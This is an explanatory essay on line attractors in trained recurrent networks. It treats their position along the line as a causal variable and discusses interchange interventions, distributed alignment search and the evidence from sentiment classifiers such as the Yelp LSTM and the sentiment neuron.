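# Line attractors in trained recurrent networks as continuous causal variables

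## Background on line attractors, integrators and patching

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of unit activities, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers built such networks for text, speech and other sequential data, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks to model how brain circuits might solve those tasks. In some networks trained to add up evidence, the hidden states stay close to a line. Evidence for one answer moves the state along the line in one direction, evidence for the other answer moves it back, and when no evidence arrives the state stays roughly where it is. A line attractor is a line of resting states that also draws in nearby states, and its two-dimensional counterpart is a plane attractor. Neuroscientists used the idea in the 1990s, before modern deep learning, to explain how the brain holds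 the eyes still between movements.

The geometry alone does not establish that the position on the line is the network's running total, because a quantity can be readable from a network's activity without affecting the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a small network in which a probe, a separate model trained to read a quantity off internal activity, recovers information that by construction plays no causal role. To show that the position matters, one has to change it. One can replace the current position with the one the network reached on another input and see whether the output changes as it would if a running total had changed. Predicting exactly what should happen after the replacement requires some dynamics and causal modelling.

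### How a hidden state can hold a number

Write $h_t$ for the hidden state after step $t$ and $x_t$ for the input at that step. The network is then a rule

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

together with a readout, usually a weighted sum $y_t = w^\top h_t + b$, which turns the state into an output. In a two-class problem the sign of $y$ gives the answer. The function $F$ may be a plain layer of units or one of the gated designs, such as the LSTM and the GRU, in which some units control how much of the old state survives each step.

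A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the network maps to itself when the input is zero or constant. For zero input, this means $h^* = F(h^*, 0)$. Trained networks rarely have enough exact fixed points to be useful, so researchers use approximate ones. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, find them by minimising the squared distance between $h$ and $F(h,0)$, starting from states the network visits while doing its task.

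Close to a fixed point, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the non-linear rule by a linear one:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} x_t, \qquad \Delta h = h - h^*.$$

$J$ is the recurrent Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which unit $i$'s next activity changes with unit $j$'s present activity. $J^{\text{inp}}$ contains the corresponding rates for the inputs.

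The eigenvectors of $J$ sort the hidden state into parts that evolve separately. A right eigenvector $r$ satisfies $Jr = \lambda r$: a displacement along $r$ keeps its direction and only changes in size, by the factor $\lambda$, at each step. A left eigenvector $\ell$ satisfies $\ell^\top J = \lambda\,\ell^\top$. If one scales the pairs so that $\ell_a^\top r_a = 1$ (the product of vectors from different pairs is zero), any displacement is a sum of right eigenvectors, and the left eigenvectors give the amounts. The amount $c_a = \ell_a^\top \Delta h$ then follows a rule of its own:

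$$c_a(t) = \lambda_a\, c_a(t-1) + \ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x_t.$$

How long does such an amount survive? With no input it shrinks as $\lambda^t$. Setting this equal to an exponential decay $e^{-t/\tau}$, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues do, gives the time constant

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|,$$

which counts in steps of the sequence. Small differences near 1 matter a great deal.

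| Eigenvalue | Time constant in steps | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | practically none |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 90% |
| 1 | infinite | 100% |

With $\lambda = 1$, the rule for $c$ becomes pure addition, so $c$ keeps its value between inputs. Every value of $c$ is therefore a fixed point, and these points form a line that can store a number. An eigenvalue slightly below 1 makes the stored total decay, and one slightly above 1 makes it grow without bound. The eigenvalue itself must be near 1, not just its magnitude, because an eigenvalue of $-1$ also has an infinite time constant but flips the sign of the stored value at every step. A line attractor has one eigenvalue near 1 and all the others clearly smaller in magnitude, so the rest of the state fades quickly. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 is fragile, since an arbitrarily small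 change in the weights can destroy it, and trained networks only come close.

An input $x$ changes the stored number by $\ell_1^\top J^{\text{inp}} x$, where $\ell_1$ is the left eigenvector of the slow mode. The state then moves along the right eigenvector $r_1$, which is therefore the direction of the line. If the Jacobian is symmetric, the two vectors are parallel and the distinction doesn't matter, but nothing in training makes a recurrent network's Jacobian symmetric.

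Both Jacobians also change from one fixed point to the next, so these vectors are local. A more general definition of a state's line coordinate is the position on the line where the network comes to rest when run from that state without input. Near a fixed point, this definition agrees with the projection on $\ell_1$. The off-line component is what remains of the state after subtracting this position, and it decays without input.

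### The integrator as a causal model

The hypothesis about such a network is that it behaves like an integrator, a model with a single number that each input raises or lowers:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v(x_t), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

where $v(x)$ is the value of an input and the output depends only on the final total $S_T$. To read this as a causal model, unroll it in time. There is one variable $S_t$ for each step, and each has exactly two causes, the previous total and the current input. An intervention cuts a variable off from its causes and sets it by hand. Fix $S_k$ at some value $s$, and the final total becomes

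$$S_T = s + v(x_{k+1}) + \dots + v(x_T).$$

Suppose the inputs of one run are worth $+2, -1, +1, +1$. The total after two steps is 1 and the final total is 3. Setting the total after the second step to $-3$ removes the influence of the first two inputs. The last two inputs still add 2, so the run ends at $-1$ and gives the opposite answer.

The network, unrolled in the same way, is a causal model too, with many more variables. The theory of causal abstraction states when the small model is a faithful simplification of the large one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the condition as an equation. With $\pi$ for the function that translates network states and interventions into those of the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$, and $\mathcal{L}_i(x)$ for the network's behaviour on input $x$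 under intervention $i$, it reads

$$\pi\big(\mathcal{L}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\pi(i)}\big(\pi(x)\big).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention first and carrying it out on the simple model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise requires interventions at the two levels to have the same effects, up to translation. The translation must also reach every state of the high-level model, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) spells out. A line of finite length cannot hold arbitrarily large totals, so under this condition the network can at best implement an integrator with a limited range.

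For a line attractor, the translation maps $h_t$ to its line coordinate and drops the off-line component. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls this dropping marginalization and connects it to a question in the philosophy of science about how far a cause keeps its effect when the background variables vary. Dropping the off-line component is legitimate only if the present position and the next input determine the next position, whatever the off-line component is. Whether this holds depends on the choice of coordinate, as the two-unit example below shows.

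### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

It is impossible to test the equation for every conceivable intervention, so researchers usually use interchange interventions, which copy part of the state from a source run into a target run and let the target run continue. Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain the method with a running sum, which is what an integrator computes over more terms. In their example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that a certain internal location holds the sum of the first two. The target input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, copying that location's state from the source run into the target run should make the network output $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$, which is not the correct sum for either input.

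Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's output under the corresponding swap. An IIA of 100% over all pairs of inputs means that no swap produced a counterexample.

Early work on patching copied whole sets of units, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues show how this can fail with a network of two hidden units that computes the logical "and" of two inputs. The hidden layer rotates the input vector by 20 degrees, and the output is true if the two hidden activities sum to more than 1.8. Suppose the target input is (false, true) and the first hidden unit is copied in from the source (true, true). In the "and" model, changing the first variable to true makes the output true. In the network, the hidden activities become 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the output is false. The network does treat its two inputs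 separately, however. If the hidden layer is rotated back by 20 degrees before the first coordinate is swapped, then rotated forward again, every swap gives the correct output.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the choice of coordinates. With one source run, its swap is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_{\text{target}} + P_1 R\,h_{\text{source}}\big),$$

where $R$ is an invertible change of coordinates, $P_1$ keeps the coordinates that supposedly encode the variable, and $P_0$ keeps all the others. Training adjusts $R$ by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after the swap agree with those of the high-level model, while the weights of the network stay as they are. The definition allows any invertible $R$, but Geiger, Wu and colleagues restrict the search to rotations. On a task that asks whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both equal or both unequal),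 DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in its best setting. The best alignment with groups of units that a brute-force search could find reached 0.60. The variables were true-or-false and the networks feed-forward, so the result speaks for the search method and leaves open how a continuous total in a recurrent network would fare.

If $R$ is a rotation and one coordinate changes hands, the swap is simply

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + u\,\big(u^\top h_{\text{source}} - u^\top h_{\text{target}}\big)$$

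for some unit vector $u$. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, uses this one-direction form and installs exactly the value observed in the source run, with no scaling. The same vector $u$ both measures the value and sets the direction of the change. A position patch on a line attractor needs two vectors:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + r_1\big(\ell_1^\top h_{\text{source}} - \ell_1^\top h_{\text{target}}\big).$$

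The left eigenvector measures the position, and the state moves along the right eigenvector. This is the DAS formula again, with the left eigenvectors as the rows of $R$, except that $R$ is generally not a rotation. The choice between orthogonal and more general linear maps comes up in practice with the counting networks in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025). On a curved line, the formula holds only for small moves, and larger moves have to follow the curve.

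### A two-unit example

A network with two units and no non-linearity is enough to show what goes wrong if one ignores the left eigenvector. Let the state evolve without input as $h_t = A h_{t-1}$, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. Any state of the form $(s, 0)$ is a fixed point, so the horizontal axis is a line attractor, and the right eigenvector for eigenvalue 1 is $(1, 0)$. The left eigenvector for the same eigenvalue is $(1, 1)$, since $(1, 1)A = (1, 1)$. The line coordinate of a state is therefore the sum of the two activities. At each step the second unit passes half of its activity to the first and keeps the other half, so the sum stays the same.

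The target run is in the state $(0, 1)$, as if an input of size 1 had just arrived at the second unit and not yet reached the line. If left alone, the state moves to $(0.5, 0.5)$, then $(0.75, 0.25)$, and eventually settles at $(1, 0)$. Its line coordinate is 1 throughout, although its component along the visible line starts at 0.

We now patch in the value 2 from a source run that rests at $(2, 0)$. Someone who has seen the line in a plot would probably replace the component along it, which is the activity of the first unit. This changes the state to $(2, 1)$. The network then moves to $(2.5, 0.5)$ and $(2.75, 0.25)$ and settles at 3, whereas an integrator with its total set to 2 would stay at 2. The patch replaced only the part of the total that had already reached the line, so the remaining 1 was still added to the patched value.

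The position patch uses the line coordinates, which are 2 for the source and 1 for the target, so it moves the target state by $2 - 1 = 1$ along $(1, 0)$. This gives $(1, 1)$, which settles at 2 as predicted. The second unit's activity stays at 1, so the off-line component does not change.

The one-direction swap with $u$ parallel to $(1, 1)$ also sets the left-eigenvector coordinate to 2. It adds half a unit to each activity, giving $(0.5, 1.5)$. This state also settles at 2, but only after a delay. If the output is the first unit's activity, the four cases compare as follows.

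| Edit | State after the edit | Output at once | Output after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Replace the component along the line | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Replace the left-eigenvector coordinate, move along the line | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Replace the left-eigenvector coordinate, move along (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 2 |

Only the position patch raises the output by 1 immediately and keeps it 1 higher from then on. Measuring only the settled output would not distinguish this patch from the one-direction swap.

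The line gives the direction in which the stored number changes, but that direction is not by itself the variable. Reading the number also requires the left eigenvector, which takes in activity off the line at the moment of measurement. The sum of the two units carries over from step to step whatever the second unit is doing, so a high-level description can track the sum and leave out the second unit. The first unit's next value can't be determined from its current value alone, because it also depends on the second unit.

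The mistake can also go unnoticed. If one replaces the first unit's activity, the error in the settled value equals the second unit's activity in the target minus its activity in the source. Had the source been at $(1, 1)$, also with a total of 2, the crude edit would have produced $(1, 1)$ and the right answer. The edit also gives the right answer whenever both runs have had time to settle. A patch made after a long stretch of uninformative input is therefore a weak test of whether one has the right coordinate, and a patch made just after an informative input is a much better one. How far apart the two eigenvectors lie in a given trained network has to be measured.

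### Five predictions for a position patch

In the linear approximation, a position patch that changes the line coordinate from $s$ to $s'$ adds $(s' - s)\,r_1$ to the hidden state. After $n$ further steps, the difference between the patched and the unpatched output is

$$\lambda_1^{\,n}\,(s' - s)\; w^\top r_1.$$

Five predictions follow from this expression and the integrator's own equation.

The output shifts immediately, by $(s' - s)\,w^\top r_1$ at $n = 0$, without further input. If the readout weights are at right angles to the line, $w^\top r_1$ is zero and the position cannot affect a linear readout at that moment. If a shift appears only after some steps, the edit has probably changed activity that feeds the position, as in the last row of the table.

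An exact integrator keeps the shift indefinitely, while a real network should keep a fraction $\lambda_1^{\,n}$, or $e^{-n/\tau}$, of it after $n$ steps. With a time constant $\tau$ of 100 steps, 61% of the shift should remain after 50 steps. Faster decay would mean that the patched state has moved back, even if the eigenvalue at the fixed point suggested slower decay.

After a patch, later inputs add to the new value as they did to the old one. They cancel out of the difference between the patched and unpatched runs, so the two runs should move in parallel. This can easily fail in a non-linear network. Near the end of a finite line, for instance, an input may move the state less than it does in the middle. The effect of an input then depends on the total so far, which is not the case in an integrator.

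An integrator keeps only the total of its inputs, so histories with equal totals are interchangeable. For example, inputs worth $+3, -1$ and inputs worth $+1, +1$ both total 2. Patches from these two runs into a third run should have the same effect, and a patch between the two should have none. A position patch copies a single number, the line coordinate, so any two sources with the same coordinate trivially give the same result. The substantive prediction is that equal totals, computed from the inputs, lead to equal line coordinates. A more demanding test exchanges the entire hidden state between two runs with equal totals, which could reveal anything else the network keeps about its history.

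The change in output should be proportional to the change in position. This test has to use the raw score $y$ rather than a probability, because the squashing function that turns scores into probabilities would make the relation nonlinear even for a perfect integrator. Curvature of the line will also make it nonlinear.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues list four predictions for a line attractor. The fixed points should lie along a line aligned with the readout weights. They should attract nearby states and then hold them. Positive and negative inputs should push the state in separable directions, and the recurrent dynamics should carry these pushes along the line. Researchers can check all four predictions without altering any runs. A network that meets them is a good candidate for a position patch, but the patch still has to be shown to work.

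### Scoring a continuous variable

IIA counts exact matches between the high-level model's output and the network's, which suits outputs that take only a few values. It is poorly suited to a running total. If the output is a number, a prediction of 2.00 and an observation of 1.98 count as a failure. If the output is a label, IIA can count a patch that did nothing as a success. Suppose a patch should lower the total from 5 to 3, and every positive total gets the same label. The integrator predicts no change of label, so a network in which the patch had no effect would still score a success. A high IIA on a two-class task may therefore be weak evidence about the size of a patch's effect, and most of the evidence comes from swaps that should change the label.

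*Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, defines a graded score for abstraction using a measure of how close the two models' results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. Exact-match IIA is the special case in which closeness is 1 for equal outputs and 0 otherwise. As an example, the paper compares ordinary addition with a model that works only in multiples of ten. The two differ by 10 whenever the last digits of the addends produce a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. An exact-match score would be 55%, even if the errors were a thousand times as large.

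A natural way to evaluate a position patch is to compute the change in output that the integrator predicts for each pair of runs, then plot the observed change against it. For a perfect integrator, the points lie on a line of slope 1 through the origin. A slope of 0.5 means the patch has half the predicted effect. The correlation can still be perfect in that case, so the slope has to be reported along with the scatter. A slope near 0 means the edited position has little or no effect on the output, however accurately it can be decoded from the state.

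Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, use a graded intervention on language models to study verb bias, the degree to which a verb prefers one of two equivalent constructions ("gave her a book" or "gave a book to her"). They average a model's activity over example sentences with a given verb and construction, then add the resulting steering vector to the model's activity on a new sentence. This shifts the model's preference towards the construction in the examples. They ask whether the verb bias encoded in the vector controls part of that shift.

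Their method first reduces the vectors to their principal components, the directions of greatest variance, of which they keep 50 out of 5,120 dimensions in the model they report, Llama-2-13B. A regression on the rescaled components then predicts the bias from the vector, and its coefficients $\beta$ define a direction. To give a vector with predicted value $\hat\eta$ a new value $\eta^*$, they make the smallest change that satisfies the regression,

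$$\Delta z = \frac{\eta^* - \hat\eta}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}\,\beta,$$

where in practice only the five components with the largest coefficients take part, and then map the result back to the original space. They score the edits by plotting the preference that each of 22 verbs induces against the verb's true bias. With unedited vectors the plot slopes upwards. When they flip every bias $b$ to $1 - b$, the slope turns negative. When they set all verbs to the same extreme value, it becomes nearly flat. The separate effect of the construction in the example sentences survives all of these edits, which suggests that the intervention left at least that part of the vector alone.

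This is good evidence that the model uses a graded quantity, and the conditions carry over easily to a line attractor. One can reverse the sign of every run's total, or give all runs the same total and check that the differences due to their earlier inputs disappear. But the test is weaker than the one an integrator allows, because Zhou and colleagues have no high-level model to predict how large each shift should be. They predict only the signs of slopes and their disappearance, while an integrator determines the size of the change for every pair of runs.

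The method also has the same difficulty as the two-unit example. It uses the regression direction $\beta$ both to measure the value and to change it, as the one-direction swap does with $u$. Principal components favour directions of high variance, which in a line attractor means the direction of the line. If the second unit of the example varied little and one kept only the first principal component, the procedure would nearly replace the first unit's activity, which is the edit that settled at 3. Zhou and colleagues describe the reduction to principal components as a practical step that the method does not strictly need. There is a good case for leaving it out for a recurrent network, because one can compute the network's Jacobian directly.

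## Sentiment classifiers that add up positive and negative words

A sentiment classifier reads a review and decides whether its author liked the film, restaurant or product. The task suits an integrator because counting favourable and unfavourable words gives the right answer for most reviews. The most detailed evidence that recurrent networks keep something like this count along a line comes from Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019). They trained four kinds of network: the LSTM, the GRU, the update gate RNN (another gated design) and the "vanilla" RNN, which has no gates. They trained each kind separately on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, also from film reviews. For each of the twelve combinations, they analysed the network that did best on validation data. Most of the numbers they report come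 from their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp.

### Finding the line

The LSTM's units show no obvious pattern when plotted one by one, but they do when analyzed together. Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three principal components account for about 90% of the variance in the hidden state, whereas the hidden state of an untrained LSTM given the same reviews spreads over many more dimensions. In a plot of the first two components, the hidden state starts each review near the middle and moves in small steps towards a positive or negative end.

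The inputs might be keeping the states in this narrow region, in which case it would not be an attractor. To test this, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network from randomly chosen states it had visited on test reviews and ran it with zero input. In every case the speed (the change in one step divided by the length of the state vector) approached zero within a few steps, and it was often small from the start.

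They then searched for fixed points by minimising $q$, the squared distance between $h$ and $F(h, 0)$ divided by the number of units, and kept every state with $q < 10^{-8}$. Below that threshold, the root-mean-square change per unit is less than 0.0001 per step. If the state kept moving at that speed in one direction for 175 steps, about the length of an average Yelp review, the total change would be less than 0.02 per unit. About 500 points met the threshold for each architecture, and other thresholds gave similar results.

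Zero input is meant to represent an uninformative word. This is reasonable here, because the average word vector is less than 0.008 from zero, and linearising around the average instead did not change the results. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) describe two other weaknesses of the search in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*. It returns a collection of fixed points without any rule for which one to use at a given hidden state. Also, the Hartman-Grobman theorem, which usually justifies linearisation, does not apply to fixed points with an eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1, and an ideal line attractor consists of such points. They add that this has not caused major problems in practice.

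The 500 points lie along a thin curve. To check that the curve was not an artefact of the two-dimensional plot, Maheswaranathan and colleagues also applied locally linear embedding, which reconstructs a curve from the relations between neighbouring points in the full space. It gives each fixed point a coordinate $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, which agrees well with the point's place in the plot. For states at rest, $\theta$ could serve as the line coordinate of a position patch. For any other state, a copy of the network would first have to settle without input.

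### From a word to the output

Suppose the network rests at a fixed point, a word $x$ arrives, and $k$ more words follow. In the linear approximation, the word's contribution to the final output through the slowest mode is

$$\big(w^\top r_1\big)\;\lambda_1^{\,k}\;\big(\ell_1^\top J^{\text{inp}} x\big).$$

The steps run from right to left, so the word first displaces the whole hidden state by $J^{\text{inp}}x$. Positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions, and neutral words have much less effect. Maheswaranathan and colleagues identified the positive, negative and neutral words with a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and sums the weights regardless of word order.

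Most of this displacement fades quickly. The part that lasts, $\ell_1^\top J^{\text{inp}}x$, is the network's counterpart of the integrator's word value $v(x)$. Its average over 100 words of each type was large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and near zero for neutral words. This held at fixed points all along the line. The left eigenvector therefore lines up with the direction that separates positive words from negative ones.

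The lasting part moves the state along the right eigenvector $r_1$, which in a line attractor points along the line. The study compares $r_1$ at each fixed point with $m$, the main direction of the set of fixed points, using random vectors of the same dimension as a baseline, and finds a high overlap. Because $\lambda_1$ is close to 1, the movement is still there $k$ words later. The readout weights $w$ also point roughly along the line, so the movement changes the output. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* interprets the two eigenvectors in the same way in recurrent networks that answer questions about causes.

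For a patch, the most important factor is $w^\top r_1$, which determines how much the output changes immediately. The evidence that $r_1$ aligns with $w$ is indirect, since it combines the alignment of $r_1$ with $m$ and of $m$ with $w$. If both cosines were 0.9, the cosine between $r_1$ and $w$ could be as low as 0.62, and if both were 0.7, it could be about zero. Computing $w^\top r_1$ directly would be easy. The angle between $\ell_1$ and $r_1$ would be equally useful, but the paper doesn't report it.

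### How long a patch should last

In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode has a time constant $\tau$ of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is about a word). The next two have time constants of about 100 tokens, and the rest fade faster. We use the formula $e^{-n/\tau}$ to turn these values into predictions for a patch. The table includes two more values of $\tau$ because the slowest time constant ranges from hundreds to thousands of tokens along the line.

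| Time constant | Left after 20 tokens | Left after 88 tokens | Left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 41% | 17% |
| 300 | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 92% | 84% |
| 3,000 | 99% | 97% | 94% |

A patch at the start of an average Yelp review should thus keep about 84% of its effect to the end if it moves the state along the slowest mode, and about 17% if along one of the next two. The effects of words fade in the same way, so an opening word counts for a little less than an equally strong closing word, and the network is at best a slightly leaky integrator.

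Variation along the line makes the prediction less definite. An anonymous conference reviewer of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' paper pointed out that both the time constant and the error of the linear approximation differ from point to point, and asked whether evidence accumulates faster where the drift is larger. The published paper does not address this. A patch that moves the state from the middle of the line towards one end may change the time constant, so the forecast should use the value at the destination. The time constant also doesn't show whether a mode decays or grows, because the definition of $\tau$ contains an absolute value. A time constant of 1,000 could belong to a slowly growing mode, in which case the patch would grow to 119% of its original size after 175 tokens. Decay is more likely, since nearly all the modes were stable.

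On short texts, the modes with time constants near 100 can't be ignored. After a twenty-word sentence they still retain 82% of their input, not much less than the slowest mode does. Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that several modes probably contribute to the network's performance, but they analyze only the slowest for simplicity. If a fifth of the stored evidence reached the output through the other modes, even a perfect patch of the slowest mode would produce only four fifths of the change that the integrator predicts, and a plot of observed against predicted changes would have a slope of 0.8. One would have to patch the other slow modes as well to account for the remaining fifth.

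### Running the linear approximation over a whole review

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the linear approximation at each step of many test reviews by computing the next state twice, once with the full LSTM and once with the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point. The two results differed by around 10% of the length of the state vector. A single word moves the state only a little, so this error may be large compared with the movement. For example, if the state has length 10 and a word moves it by 0.5, an error of 10% is twice as large as the movement. The study doesn't report the error relative to the movement.

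The comparison also restarts from the true state at every step. When the linear system runs for many steps on its own output, errors accumulate and the two trajectories diverge. A line attractor is especially prone to this because errors along the line persist, for the same reason evidence does, while errors off it fade. Over 175 words, independent errors of equal size add up to about 13 times a single error, and equal errors in the same direction add up to 175 times. Used as a classifier, the linearised LSTM did much worse than the original, although the paper gives no number. The paper concludes that a single linearised version cannot replace the full network.

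A linear model trained directly on the task, however, was only around 3% worse than the LSTM. The linearised LSTM therefore fails because the approximation is inaccurate, not because linear models can't do the task well. But the trained linear model and the LSTM could reach similar accuracy with different internal variables, so the comparison doesn't show that they work the same way and can't replace an intervention.

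Smith and colleagues found that errors accumulated in the same way on other tasks, and they could compare ordinary linearisation with the true network only one step ahead. They therefore train a second system alongside the network. It updates the point of linearisation at every step and can run through a whole trial without being reset to the true state. They tried it on two artificial tasks and on recordings from a monkey's brain, but not on sentiment. Training the two together can also change the network that the second system is meant to describe. On a memory task, a GRU ended up with a different arrangement of fixed points, even when it started from weights that had already learned the task. The method therefore produces networks that are easier to analyse, rather than explaining a sentiment classifier that already exists.

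The linear approximation's failure over whole documents matters less for a position patch, because the patch uses the eigenvectors only at the moment of the edit and the full network computes every later step. The failure does make the predicted size of the effect at the end of the review unreliable. If the patched run deviates from that prediction, one would have to find out whether the integrator account is wrong or only the linear approximation.

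### Accuracy against a plain sum of words

The bag-of-words classifier is itself an integrator, since it gives every word a fixed value and classifies a text by the total. The test accuracies reported by Maheswaranathan and colleagues are therefore a direct comparison of the high-level model with the networks.

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
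| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update gate RNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beats every network. On the Stanford sentences, the GRU and the LSTM beat it by half a percentage point or less, and the update gate RNN is two points behind it. All three gated networks have a clear advantage only on Yelp, of 1.7 to 2.5 points. The paper's remark that the gated networks did a few percentage points better than the bag of words is therefore true only of Yelp.

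We would expect these figures if the networks mostly add up words, but they are weak evidence for it, because two classifiers that are each right on 88% of reviews can still disagree on as many as 24%. Shuffling the words is a better test. It doesn't change a review's total, so an exact integrator would lose no accuracy. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, ran this test on a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. The GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, which brought it close to the bag-of-words model. Most of its correct answers evidently don't depend on word order, and those that do involve words such as "not", which change the value of the words after them.

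The vanilla RNN trained on Yelp is an exception. Its hidden states show an unstable oscillation, which the paper refers to as another solution to the task. A state that keeps oscillating never settles, so the line coordinate, which is defined by settling, does not exist, and the effect of a patch might depend on the phase of the oscillation when the patch is made. The difference does not show in the network's accuracy, which at 92.96% is within half a point of the bag of words.

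### The missing swap

No published study appears to have made a position patch in a recurrent sentiment classifier. The 2019 study starts the network from chosen states and tracks how they settle, but it never takes the position the network reached on one review and substitutes it while the network processes another. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo edit networks trained on a small artificial language, but their edit removes an effect of activity off the line.

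Work on transformers comes closer. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses pairs of prompts such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". It copies activity from one prompt's run into the other's, in one version only along a single sentiment direction, and measures how often the predicted sentiment flips. A successful swap is evidence that the model represents sentiment along a direction. But a transformer does not compress everything it has read into one hidden state that it updates word by word, so the result does not show whether a recurrent network would hold the swapped value for another hundred words and add new words to it correctly.

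The geometry of the recurrent classifiers supports some of the integrator's predictions better than others. The alignment of line and readout suggests that a patch would shift the output immediately, and the eigenvalues suggest that much of the shift would last. There is also some reason to expect later words to add to the patched value as usual, since positive and negative words have opposite effects at every fixed point. But the figures are averages over 100 words and could hide large differences between individual words. It is also still an assumption that the change in output is proportional to the change in position.

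An easy experiment would be to run pairs of Yelp reviews with different totals, swap their line coordinates halfway through, just after an informative word, and let each run continue with its own remaining text. With a time constant of 1,000, about 92% of the initial change in output should remain at the end. Moving the state by the same distance in other directions would show whether the effect is specific to the line.

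### The sentiment unit

Two years before the line attractor study, a different group changed a sentiment variable by hand. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a multiplicative LSTM, a variant of the LSTM, with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text (roughly, the next character). The training data was more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. When they later fitted a sentiment classifier to the network's final state, they found that it relied almost entirely on one unit. On IMDB reviews, the distribution of this unit's final values had two separate peaks, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

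Radford and colleagues then used the model to generate reviews while holding the unit at $-1$ or $1$ at every step. With the unit at $1$, the printed samples are mostly enthusiastic. With the unit at $-1$, all the samples contain negative sentences, but some also contain positive ones, and one begins "Great little item". They suggest that the training data may explain this, since five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one.

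This intervention shows, as the 2019 geometry does not, that changing the unit changes what the network produces, in the expected direction. It is limited evidence about a continuous variable because the experiment used only two values, both extreme, so the effect of values in between is unknown. The generated text was also not scored for sentiment, so its sentiment cannot be plotted against the unit's value. Extreme settings are also risky because an edited state can activate units that are silent on all natural inputs and change the output through them, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) demonstrates with a small constructed circuit.

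Holding the unit fixed also rules out any test of integration. An integrator should keep a patched value and add later inputs to it, but the experimenters reset the value at every step, so the network could do neither. During generation, even a brief push could have a lasting effect simply because it made the first few words negative and the model reads back its own output. To test the network's memory, one would have to feed the same text to the edited and unedited runs.

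In any case, the unit probably does not hold a running total. Radford and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the review's local sentiment, and they suspect that the model concentrates on the last few sentences of long documents. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), shows a sentence ending "got lost in the film", where the unit's value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end of the sentence. An integrator with fixed word values would not change at that point, because "in the film" has no sentiment of its own.

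The network also keeps sentiment outside this unit. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the classifier without the sentiment unit. Accuracy fell only from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB, and it rose slightly on the Stanford sentences, from 91.76% to 91.87%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment unit alone. Only about 2% of such random sets include the sentiment unit, so the information must be spread widely. These results show what a new classifier can read from the state, but not which units the language model itself uses when it writes. Still, overwriting one unit leaves many other traces of the old sentiment in place, which might be another reason for the mixed samples. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* reports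 that in counting networks, too, swapping single units worked less well than swapping a learned subspace.

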